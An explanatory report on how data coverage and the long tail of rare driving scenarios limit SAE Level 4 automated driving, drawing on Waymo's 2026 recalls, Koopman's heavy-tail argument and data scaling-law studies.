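# Data coverage and the long tail of driving scenarios in reaching SAE Level 4 automated driving

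## What Level 4 driving requires and what counts as evidence

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the work of driving a vehicle on public roads. At Level 4, the second-highest level on the SAE scale, the system does all of it within stated limits, and nobody in the vehicle has to stand ready to help. Most situations such a vehicle meets are routine, but it also meets a very large number of kinds of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Engineers call these the long tail. Developers train the system on recorded driving and then test it, so they need to know how well their data and tests represent what the vehicle will meet. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the data and tests include. It is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the situations that can occur on the road.

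### The SAE levels

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can run a Level 2 feature on the freeway and a Level 4 parking feature an hour later. The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination or route.

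| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise throughout |
| 3 | Drives, within stated limits | Take over when the system signals |
| 4 | Drives and brings itself to a safe stop, within stated limits | Nothing |
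| 5 | The same, without limits on where or when | Nothing |

A person must supervise a Level 2 feature, while a Level 4 feature needs no supervision. The level describes the role the developer designed for the person, so it does not depend on how well the software drives or whether the person pays attention. A Level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a correction is still a Level 2 car, and the person behind the wheel must still handle any situation the software has never encountered. At Level 4, the system must handle every such situation itself. A developer can therefore tolerate a long tail of rare situations at Level 2, but at Level 4 it becomes most of the problem.

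Level 3 sits in between. J3016 is also published jointly with ISO, the international standards body. That edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives the example of a feature that drives by itself in freeway traffic jams. When it reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, it signals the user and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over. Some Level 3 features can also pull over unaided when the shoulder is clear, but a Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop whenever it needs one, even where there is no shoulder. This is much harder to demonstrate than good average performance.

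The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO and SAE began a joint revision in August 2023, listed under the planned number CD TS 22736, but ISO was still selling the 2021 first edition in July 2026, and in September the British standards catalog showed it as current and under review. The one related addition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), a short companion for heavy vehicles. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the J3016 scale and found a gap between what it covers and what these groups need to know. They want an update, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

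### The terms, with road examples

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5, such as the equipment that drives an empty taxi to its next passenger. Lane-keeping assistance performs only part of that task, so it is not an ADS even if it works smoothly.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather, hours and area, for which the developer designed the ADS. The examples in Standardland's standards glossary, *ODD*, are a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. According to *Road Vehicles*, ISO's standard for describing ODDs, Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that its ODD has no limits.

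Defining an ODD makes the driving task smaller only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the ODD. According to guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle drives safely inside the ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Excluding construction zones from the ODD is of little use if the car can't recognize one, and a road crew can set one up overnight on a road the car has driven many times.

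When the system cannot or should not continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. In the ISO/SAE edition's example, a driverless car in a city center has a fault, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The definition also allows the car to stop in the lane it was traveling in. "Minimal" is therefore relative to the circumstances, and a car stopped in a live freeway lane at night may meet the definition and still be in some danger.

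A scenario is a short stretch of traffic described by its road, its conditions, the road users in it and their movements. For example, an ADS is driving at 60 miles per hour in the right-hand lane of a dry four-lane freeway at dusk when a car cuts across three lanes in front of it. A different gap or speed makes another version of the same scenario, possibly a much harder one. ASAM, an industry body that writes standards for vehicle testing, points out that the scenarios a vehicle can meet depend on its ODD. A shuttle on a fixed urban route has to cope with cyclists and pedestrians, which a system confined to dry divided highways rarely meets.

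An edge case is a situation with too few examples, or none, in the training and test data. A coned-off freeway lane is familiar to human drivers, but a night closure is an edge case for a system if its developer's recordings contain only a handful. A bizarre sight stops being an edge case once the data contain many examples of it. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, August 2026) described cars in 15 American cities that kept meeting situations "they have no script to handle".

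Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a kind of situation, per mile or per hour. Police sometimes slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes, a maneuver called a traffic break. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets one traffic break per million freeway miles. A person who drives 10,000 freeway miles a year would see one every hundred years on average, while a fleet that covers a million freeway miles a week would average one a week. Exposure also depends on the ODD, since a car that never uses freeways never meets a traffic break.

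### Who runs driverless services in December 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that in October the company had roughly 4,000 cars and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, and that it plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of this year. Counts of its cities range from 13 to 15, depending on how one groups neighboring places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio.

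Baidu is the most prominent operator in China, and its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives about 34 million kilometers of automated driving in the third quarter and more than 390 million (about 240 million miles) in total. These numbers are not directly comparable with Waymo's. The 30 cities range from road testing to fully driverless service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), and the automated kilometers are not necessarily driverless. Apollo Go also stopped taking paid orders across Wuhan, long its showcase city, after many cars stopped abnormally there in late March. In November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return. It also runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai. Pony AI, another Chinese operator, plans with Uber to put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads, The Star reported in August.

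The remaining services are much smaller. Tesla began its automated rides in 2025. Elon Musk told shareholders this month that its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely, according to a CNBC report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a purpose-built vehicle that also has no steering wheel. Uber and Motional, a company backed by Hyundai, took the safety drivers out of their robotaxis there at the start of December. Among truck developers, Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. Kodiak has said it will not start driverless highway runs until it completes its safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) reported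 that the research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Four kinds of evidence

A developer can use miles driven, scenario tests, simulation and the in-service record to persuade a regulator, an insurer or its own management that an ADS is safe enough. Miles driven on public roads before release, usually with a safety driver, show how the system handles the normal mix of traffic situations, but they include few serious crashes or rare situations, so they provide little evidence about either until the total is very large. Scenario tests show whether the system can handle a particular situation repeatedly, but not whether the list of situations is complete. Simulation lets a developer run dangerous and rare events as often as it likes, but the results are reliable only to the extent that simulated road users behave like real ones. The in-service record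 shows what happened to real people with no driver in the car, but it is available only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and it covers the software and roads of recent months, which may have changed since.

No developer relies on only one of these. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel and tens of billions in simulation, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company argues that replaying recorded drives is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react when the tested car brakes or swerves. It also accepts that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

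Waymo's freeway service is a fair test of how far that much evidence goes. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July. The incursions recurred, and on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. Days after the ban, Waymo stopped freeway driving in every market where it had offered it, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles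 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo shrank its ODD because its record in service had shown a weakness. Waymo presumably tested freeway work zones before it went back in July. If so, the tests may have included too few of the forms that work zones take, or the tests may have been adequate and the repair inadequate. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened. A company can have a good overall crash record, as Waymo says it does, and still fail repeatedly in one specific way, and a regulator may act on that failure without disputing the overall record.

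### The order of the work

New kinds of driving situation keep appearing however long the cars drive, and a system learns less from each additional million ordinary miles. It therefore makes sense for a Level 4 developer to start with the operational design domain (ODD), which determines the situations the data must cover. The developer can then calculate how many miles it would take to prove safety by driving alone. A test fleet often can't drive that many, so the developer also needs to measure what the data still lack and deliberately look for those cases. Simulation or a closed course can cover cases that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. Some situations will still be missed, so the vehicle also needs a way to stop safely and, in most services, remote staff who can advise it. The developer decides whether to release the system only after these steps, and must keep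 checking that decision against how the cars perform on the road.

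## Why rare situations do not run out

Anyone who drives for long enough sees a few strange things, and they are mostly different for each driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, lists some of his own in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, including chairs left in the street to hold a parking space, students running across a busy road from the bus just before class, and a stop sign at a naval air station that makes drivers give way to jets. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Such sights belong to the long tail, and statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events make up so much of its probability.

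Koopman compares the problem to estimating the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly not include one, and it will probably not include a million-dollar prize either. An estimate based on those tickets would get the small prizes about right but miss the largest ones. Severe crashes are missing from driving data for the same reason: they are too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

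### Two worlds with the same hazard rate

Koopman's argument depends on how hazards are spread over different kinds of event, not just on how rare they are. In hypothetical World A, there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average. In World B, there are a million kinds, and a car meets each once per billion miles on average. A car in either world meets a hazard about every 1,000 miles, so a developer who only counts hazards cannot tell which world its cars are in.

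Now suppose that the developer fixes each kind of hazard the first time a car meets it, and that the fix always works. If hazards arrive at random, the chance that a kind that turns up once per *m* miles is still unseen after *n* miles is e^(−n/m). After 10 million miles in World A, n/m is 10 and the chance is about 0.000045. With 1,000 kinds, an average of 0.045 remain unseen, which means there is about a 1 in 22 chance that any are left. Cars then meet a new kind of hazard once per 22 million miles on average.

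In World B, n/m is only 0.01 after the same 10 million miles. The cars have met about 10,000 hazards, as many as in World A, but nearly all were of different kinds, and about 990,000 kinds remain. The developer has made almost ten times as many fixes as in World A, but the fleet still meets a new kind of hazard every 1,010 miles.

| Miles driven so far | Miles per new hazard in World A | Miles per new hazard in World B |
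|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 2,700 | 1,001 |
| 10 million | 22 million | 1,010 |
| 100 million | Practically none left | 1,105 |
| 1 billion | Practically none left | 2,700 |
| 10 billion | Practically none left | 22 million |

A fleet in World B goes through the same stages as one in World A but takes a thousand times as many miles to do so. After 200 million driverless miles, the distance Waymo has logged, a fleet in World B would meet a new hazard about every 1,200 miles.

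At a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*) made the argument with larger numbers, assuming one unsafe "surprise" per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers find only about 1% of them. Fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, which is almost no improvement for a billion miles of testing.

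Real roads presumably mix the two worlds, and the mixture may be the most misleading case. Suppose half the hazards a car meets come from a short list like World A's and half from a long one like World B's. Over the first 3 million miles, the interval between new hazards grows from 1,000 miles to about 1,900, which looks like excellent progress. Over the next 97 million miles, it reaches only about 2,200. Koopman calls this a ceiling. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a process of driving until something fails and then fixing it.

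Koopman's warning depends on how heavy the tail is, which he leaves open. In his 2018 slides he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in his 2026 essay he still writes that the distribution "might" be too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. A developer can get some idea of how heavy the tail is from how often hazards repeat in its own logs. In World A the same hazards keep coming back, while in World B only about 50 of the first 10,000 are repeats. Estimates of the unseen share, the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the data, use the same idea.

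### Combinations of ordinary things

A million kinds of hazard is plausible because most of them need nothing unusual. Koopman gives an example that combines a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any training set contains. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If a road worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on it, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign around to "slow".

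The two scenes may look almost the same to a camera, and each clue that separates them can fail. The worker probably wears a high-visibility vest, but the construction zone may be around a corner. A detailed, up-to-date map would show where the permanent signs are, but the car may not have one. Around schools, a stop sign can have still more meanings. A crossing guard may hold out a stop paddle to keep drivers stopped, or let it hang at one side when it has no meaning for them. A school bus may have its stop arm extended or folded away, and a student may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

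The number of possible combinations of ordinary things grows quickly as more of them are combined. Suppose a system can recognize 1,000 such things, including objects, gestures, weather and road features. They form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Most triples call for no special response, but if one in a thousand does, there are about 166,000 situations in which a driver must act differently, even though every object in them is familiar. These situations are also rare. If three things each appear in one scene in a hundred, independently of one another, all three appear together in one scene in a million. Real things are not independent (traffic cones and road workers tend to appear together), so some combinations are much more common than this and others are rarer.

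Waymo's freeway trouble may have been partly of this kind. In July 2026 the company filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could drive at speed into construction zones because they failed to recognize the zone, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Where priority was the problem, the car may have recognized the zone and still driven into it to avoid another hazard.

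### Rare in the data, not on the road

Koopman stresses that something common on the road can still be an edge case if the training data contain too little of it. A developer that keeps its cars away from construction zones will have few people in high-visibility vests in its data, even though road crews wear them every day. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or around construction, where people wear yellow.

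A gap in the data can also lie between two familiar conditions. If a system is trained on dry days and wet days, a road that is still damp after rain falls between the two clusters of examples, and the system might treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both clusters, so the system has no similar examples to extrapolate from. Engineers usually think of frozen roads when they plan data collection, but damp roads are easier to miss because they resemble conditions the system already handles.

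Not everyone uses the term "edge case" this way. Tech Brew's article on edge cases does not count Waymo's difficulties with school buses, because school buses are common. Koopman, by contrast, defines any mistake as an edge case unless equipment failed. A good objection is that a system can have thousands of examples of a situation and still weigh two goals wrongly, as the July filing on construction zones suggests, and more examples would not obviously fix that. Koopman is still right that a developer cannot tell from how often an event happens on the road whether its system is ready for it.

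### The police hand-signal recall

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning officers who direct traffic by hand. The second shows that a situation does not have to be very strange to cause a failure. According to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, a car that had first stopped for an officer's signal might not stay stopped, and could enter the intersection without permission. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of September 17. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took that to be the entire fleet.

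Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car obeyed an officer, who was then temporarily blocked from view. Officers directing traffic are uncommon but not extraordinary, and drivers' views are often blocked. A person who loses sight of the officer remembers the instruction and waits. The car apparently did not retain the instruction, though the public accounts do not explain why.

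Waymo completed the software update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It is unclear whether the update covers more than the obstructed officer. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what the car will do if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, or if the officer's detour leads onto a freeway that the car is not allowed to use. He expects Waymo to solve such cases as they arise, one recall at a time, which works in World A.

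An earlier recall gives some reason for doubt. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. This is nearly the same error as with the officer, since the car stops correctly but leaves too soon. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Waymo had updated all the affected cars by November 17, 2025. Yet cars with software from before mid-September 2026 still had the hand-signal defect, so any improvement with buses did not carry over to officers.

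Waymo's remedy may not have worked for school buses either. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because the cars kept passing them, and most of the violations came after Waymo had announced the remedy. Koopman suspects that unwanted behavior is harder to train away with end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions, though he admits this is speculation. In any case, the table of the two worlds generously assumes that a developer fixes each hazard the first time it appears, so real progress will be slower than the table suggests.

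The buses and the officer also show that the number of kinds of hazard depends on how well the system generalizes, as well as on the roads. The school bus, the officer, the crossing guard and the road worker are one kind for a system that has learned to stay stopped until whoever stopped it gives a release, but four for a system that has to learn each separately, with the obstructed officer as a fifth. I expect much of the disagreement about the long tail is about how well systems generalize.

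### What a larger fleet meets

A developer with a small fleet can go a long time without noticing any of this. If each car drove 200 miles a day, ten test cars would encounter a once-per-million-mile event about every 16 months. A fleet of 700 would encounter it about once a week, a fleet of 4,488 about six times a week, and the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans for the end of 2027 about four times a day. A particular World B event, which happens once per billion miles, would occur about every three years in a fleet of 4,488 and about every eight months in a fleet of 20,000.

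The risk per mile is the same in a large fleet as in a small one, so a passenger is no worse off. But the number of incidents grows with the fleet, and so does the number of people hurt if some of them are serious. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (2018), the engineer Matthew Squair drew this conclusion from Koopman's argument and wrote that a tenfold increase in vehicles makes very rare events visible. Koopman's phrase "Getting lucky doesn't scale" means that a near miss that did no harm with ten cars will sooner or later happen with somebody in the way when there are thousands.

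The closed freeway lanes fit the pattern. Rivers counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. The incidents may have been rare per freeway mile, but the public accounts do not give the mileage.

A large fleet's one real advantage is that it gets through the list faster. At 200 miles a day, 20,000 cars would cover the 10 billion miles that nearly exhaust World B in about seven years. But the public would be present at about a million first encounters along the way. Every fix would also have to work, and the list would have to stay fixed. Koopman doubts that it would, since the world keeps changing. Expanding to new cities also brings local habits, such as the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

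### What crash records show

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, a research report from the University of California, looks for edge cases among the crashes of automated driving systems in NHTSA's database. Each record includes a short written account of the crash, and the report describes two ways of searching these accounts with large language models. In one, the model picks out accounts that contain high-risk words and phrases or that differ from the rest. In the other, it turns each account into a set of variables, and the researchers then apply hierarchical clustering, which groups similar crashes step by step and leaves the unusual ones in small groups of their own.

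Compared with the other crashes, the edge cases more often involved odd behavior by the other party, people outside motor vehicles such as pedestrians and cyclists, and something abnormal about the road. The automated system had also disengaged more often, meaning that it switched off or a person took over. Most of these features concern people and places rather than the car's equipment, which fits the idea that the long tail comes from the roads.

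Part of this finding comes from the method, though, because a search for unusual narratives will tend to return crashes with unusual behavior in them. Crash records also lack exposure data, so they can't show how often cars meet odd situations and get through them. They leave out incidents that did no damage, so the 11 closed-lane incidents of last fall would not appear. A researcher would need to know how often new crashes repeat old ones to tell World A from World B.

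### People also meet novelty

Human drivers cope with most rare situations, even though they have seen far fewer of them than any robotaxi fleet. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first got caught in one on a California freeway, but when he saw the patrol car's lights, he slowed down and stayed behind it. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed because something felt wrong. The dog was straining on its hind legs against a cable leash too thin to see, and the car would have caught the leash if he had driven between them.

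Olson argues that developers should stop trying to collect every edge case, because the tail is so long that a car will always meet something new. A 16-year-old just out of driver's education, by contrast, can reason through a situation without having seen it before. A system that understands how people behave would also need much less data than one that memorizes. If he is right, developers can shorten the tail by improving a system's reasoning, but not by collecting more miles.

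Koopman agrees about people but is much more doubtful about machines. He holds that machine learning has no common sense and is over-confident in the cases it has not learned, and he thinks robotaxis will need remote human help for a long time. That seems to me too sweeping as a claim about what machines can ever do, but the recalls support it as a description of the cars now on the road. The driver who slows down for the dog needs to notice early enough that something is off, but he does not need to know about leashes.

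The other half of the reply is that a Level 4 system only has to reduce risk enough, not handle everything. This is correct, and it is the strongest objection to reading the two worlds as a proof that Level 4 driving cannot work. World B's hazard every 1,000 miles might be a moment of awkward braking, and a system with a million unfixed hazards could still hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Koopman accepts the principle, and his question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to live with the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it happens at all, though he bases this judgment on the news and not on a calculation.

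Koopman disagrees with the industry about what "enough" means. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he treats a net reduction in harm as the starting point and expects public acceptance to depend on more than that. If a fleet's software misreads an officer's signal, the mistake is not limited to one car, as it would be with a human driver. Every car running that software may repeat it at the next intersection where an officer is directing traffic, until the developer finds the cause and the fix works.

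## Why more ordinary driving data helps slowly

The table of Worlds A and B assumed that a developer deals with a kind of hazard the first time a car meets it. A system that learns from data seldom learns enough from one encounter. A developer trains a neural network on batches of recorded driving. After each batch, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on that batch. It calculates the adjustment from the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each parameter. A rare scene affects the network only through its contribution to the gradient, and a great many ordinary scenes contribute to it too.

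### The curse of rarity

Two engineers at the University of Michigan, Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, worked out how much the ordinary scenes get in the way. They split the training samples into normal ones and critical ones, which include near misses as well as crashes. In their model, normal samples push the parameters in random directions that cancel out on average, so the whole useful signal comes from the critical samples. They then compare two estimates of the gradient. One averages over every sample in the batch, and the other counts each normal sample as zero. Both are right on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how much an estimate scatters from batch to batch:

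variance using all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical samples only

Here ρ is the share of critical samples. If ρ is one in a million, the estimate that includes ordinary driving has at least a million times the variance of the estimate that uses only critical samples.

Suppose one driving sample in a million is critical, and every sample pushes a network parameter by one unit. Critical samples always push it in the right direction, while normal ones push it at random. A million samples then contain about one useful push, while the random pushes add up to a drift of about 1,000 units in either direction. The useful pushes match the drift only after a trillion samples, when each totals about a million units. If a fraction ρ of samples is critical, a car needs about 1/ρ samples to meet a critical event once, but the network needs about 1/ρ² to learn from it.

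The factor of a million is a ratio between two estimates. In the journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, and their theorem gives only the ratio. In the simple case above, the scatter hardly changes as critical events get rarer, but the signal shrinks.

The theorem also assumes that how strongly a sample changes the network's parameters does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random, and that the argument does not strictly require it. The assumption is doubtful later in training. A network that has learned to keep its lane makes small errors on ordinary lane-keeping samples, so they change the parameters less, while an unfamiliar near miss still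 changes them a lot. The real penalty could then be well below a million.

Waymo runs a commercial Level 4 service, so Liu and Feng's statement that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available, made in 2022 and repeated in 2024, is out of date. The rarity of critical events has slowed developers but has not kept them from running a service within a limited ODD. It may still slow the later stages of development most, because a safer system has fewer of the critical events it needs to learn from.

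### Mobileye's exponent

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, argue that the noise in Liu and Feng's model does not fade, because ordinary samples keep changing the network even after it has learned them. In most scenes a driver could rightly do several things, but a recording contains only one of them. If one driver passes a slow truck and another stays behind it, the two recordings push the network's probabilities in opposite directions, even if those probabilities were already right.

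In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they argue that error falls only as a small power of the number of training samples, T:

error ∝ T^(−α), with α = (β − 1)/2β

In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common kind of situation has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail.

A companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), derives how many samples a network needs to learn a rare kind of situation. A kind with probability p appears about pT times in T samples, so its signal grows in proportion to pT. The noise from common samples grows like a random walk and spreads over the d dimensions of the input, so only about √(T/d) of it falls in the direction that matters for this kind. The network learns the kind once pT exceeds √(T/d), which takes about 1/(dp²) samples. The trillion-sample example has the same 1/p² dependence.

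The remaining error, ε, is the total probability of the kinds the network has not yet learned. Under a Zipf distribution, the rarest kind learned so far has a probability of about ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p gives the exponent (β − 1)/(2β), which is 0.1 when β is 1.25.

Cutting the error from 10^-2 to 10^-6 means dividing it by 10^4. With an exponent of 0.1, the data must grow by a factor of (10^4)^(1/0.1), or 10^40. A developer that started with a single mile would therefore need 10^40 miles. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so they would take about 10^27 years to drive that far.

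| β | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 times as much | 10^12 times as much |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 10^16 times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 64 times | 10^24 times |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10^40 times |

Noise from common samples halves the exponent. Without it, the network would need to train on each kind of sample only about once. Even then, at β = 1.25, the same improvement would take 10^20 times the data, which is more than anyone could collect.

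The proof describes a very simple learner, with one hidden layer, that learns from one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a single common type, whose correct label is either of two answers with equal probability, and the rest come from a Zipf tail with fixed labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that deep networks would do worse. The noise estimate also holds only while the units that recognize rare examples still respond to common ones. In the solution that the proof constructs, those units are switched off for common examples and so receive no updates from them. The post does not show how long the units keep responding to common examples during training.

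The paper also does not measure β for driving. In the paper, a β of 1.25 corresponds to the exponent of 0.1 or less that it attributes to Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models. Chinchilla's own fit had a data exponent of about 0.28 for the loss above a fixed floor that more data cannot remove. Exponents below 0.1 come from an earlier OpenAI study that fitted no floor. The 10^40 is best read as an illustration of how steeply the data requirement rises when the exponent is small.

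Mobileye also has a stake in the conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, had argued that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts, and the 2026 post introduces Meteor, an in-house tool that finds classes of failure and concentrates training on them. One of their points doesn't depend on any exponent, though. Training minimizes average error, and if a car always fails to recognize a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, that adds almost nothing to the average, which could improve for years while the failure remains.

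### What the measured curves show

Researchers at three companies have fitted curves of this kind to driving models. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA on *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked at Waymo on *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. All three groups tested their models in two ways. An open-loop test compares the path a model proposes with the path a person drove in a recording, so the model's mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so a small error can lead it into a situation it has never encountered.

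| Study | Largest training set | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 million clips, over 30,000 hours | Error falls with exponent 0.188, no floor | No power law; safety gains slow after about 200,000 clips |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Error falls with exponent 0.396 above a floor | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Error falls as a power of computation, above a floor | Failures keep falling as computation grows |

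NVIDIA's exponent is four times Mobileye's, but it applies only to the part of the error above the floor. On the fitted curve, going from 16 hours of data to 8,192 cuts the error by about 42%, a drop that a pure power law would match with an exponent of only about 0.09. The last doubling, from 4,096 hours, reduced the average miss at the end of a three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 meters. Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting the error by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours, and by their fit even unlimited data would cut it by only about 7%. So 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the exponent of open-loop error, although the slow improvement does not show that Mobileye is right about the cause.

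The floor depends partly on the model. Naumann and colleagues found that a larger network needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's best result. They also found that lane keeping, which made up 92% of the data, improved faster than lane changes, which made up 3%.

In closed-loop tests, however, the NVIDIA models stopped improving at about one kilometer between failures, and neither a larger planning module nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation, because a model trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. But they tested only two highway scenarios with little traffic, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about closed-loop driving.

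Waymo's result is the best evidence that scale helps in closed loop. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on 5.6 million miles of human driving, and simulated failures fell as training computation grew. They counted a run as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Their models received positions and maps already extracted by other software, so they did not have to learn perception, and model size grew along with the data. These differences may explain why NVIDIA saw a plateau and Waymo did not. The study supports scaling models, data and computation together, but it does not show that more miles alone are enough.

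Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), goes further than the study by presenting the result as a sign that more data and computation can improve real-world driving. Baniodeh and colleagues, who tested in simulation, caution that their experiments cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for closed-loop failures. They also found that, for the same amount of computation, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs far more data. They suspect one reason is that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the recordings.

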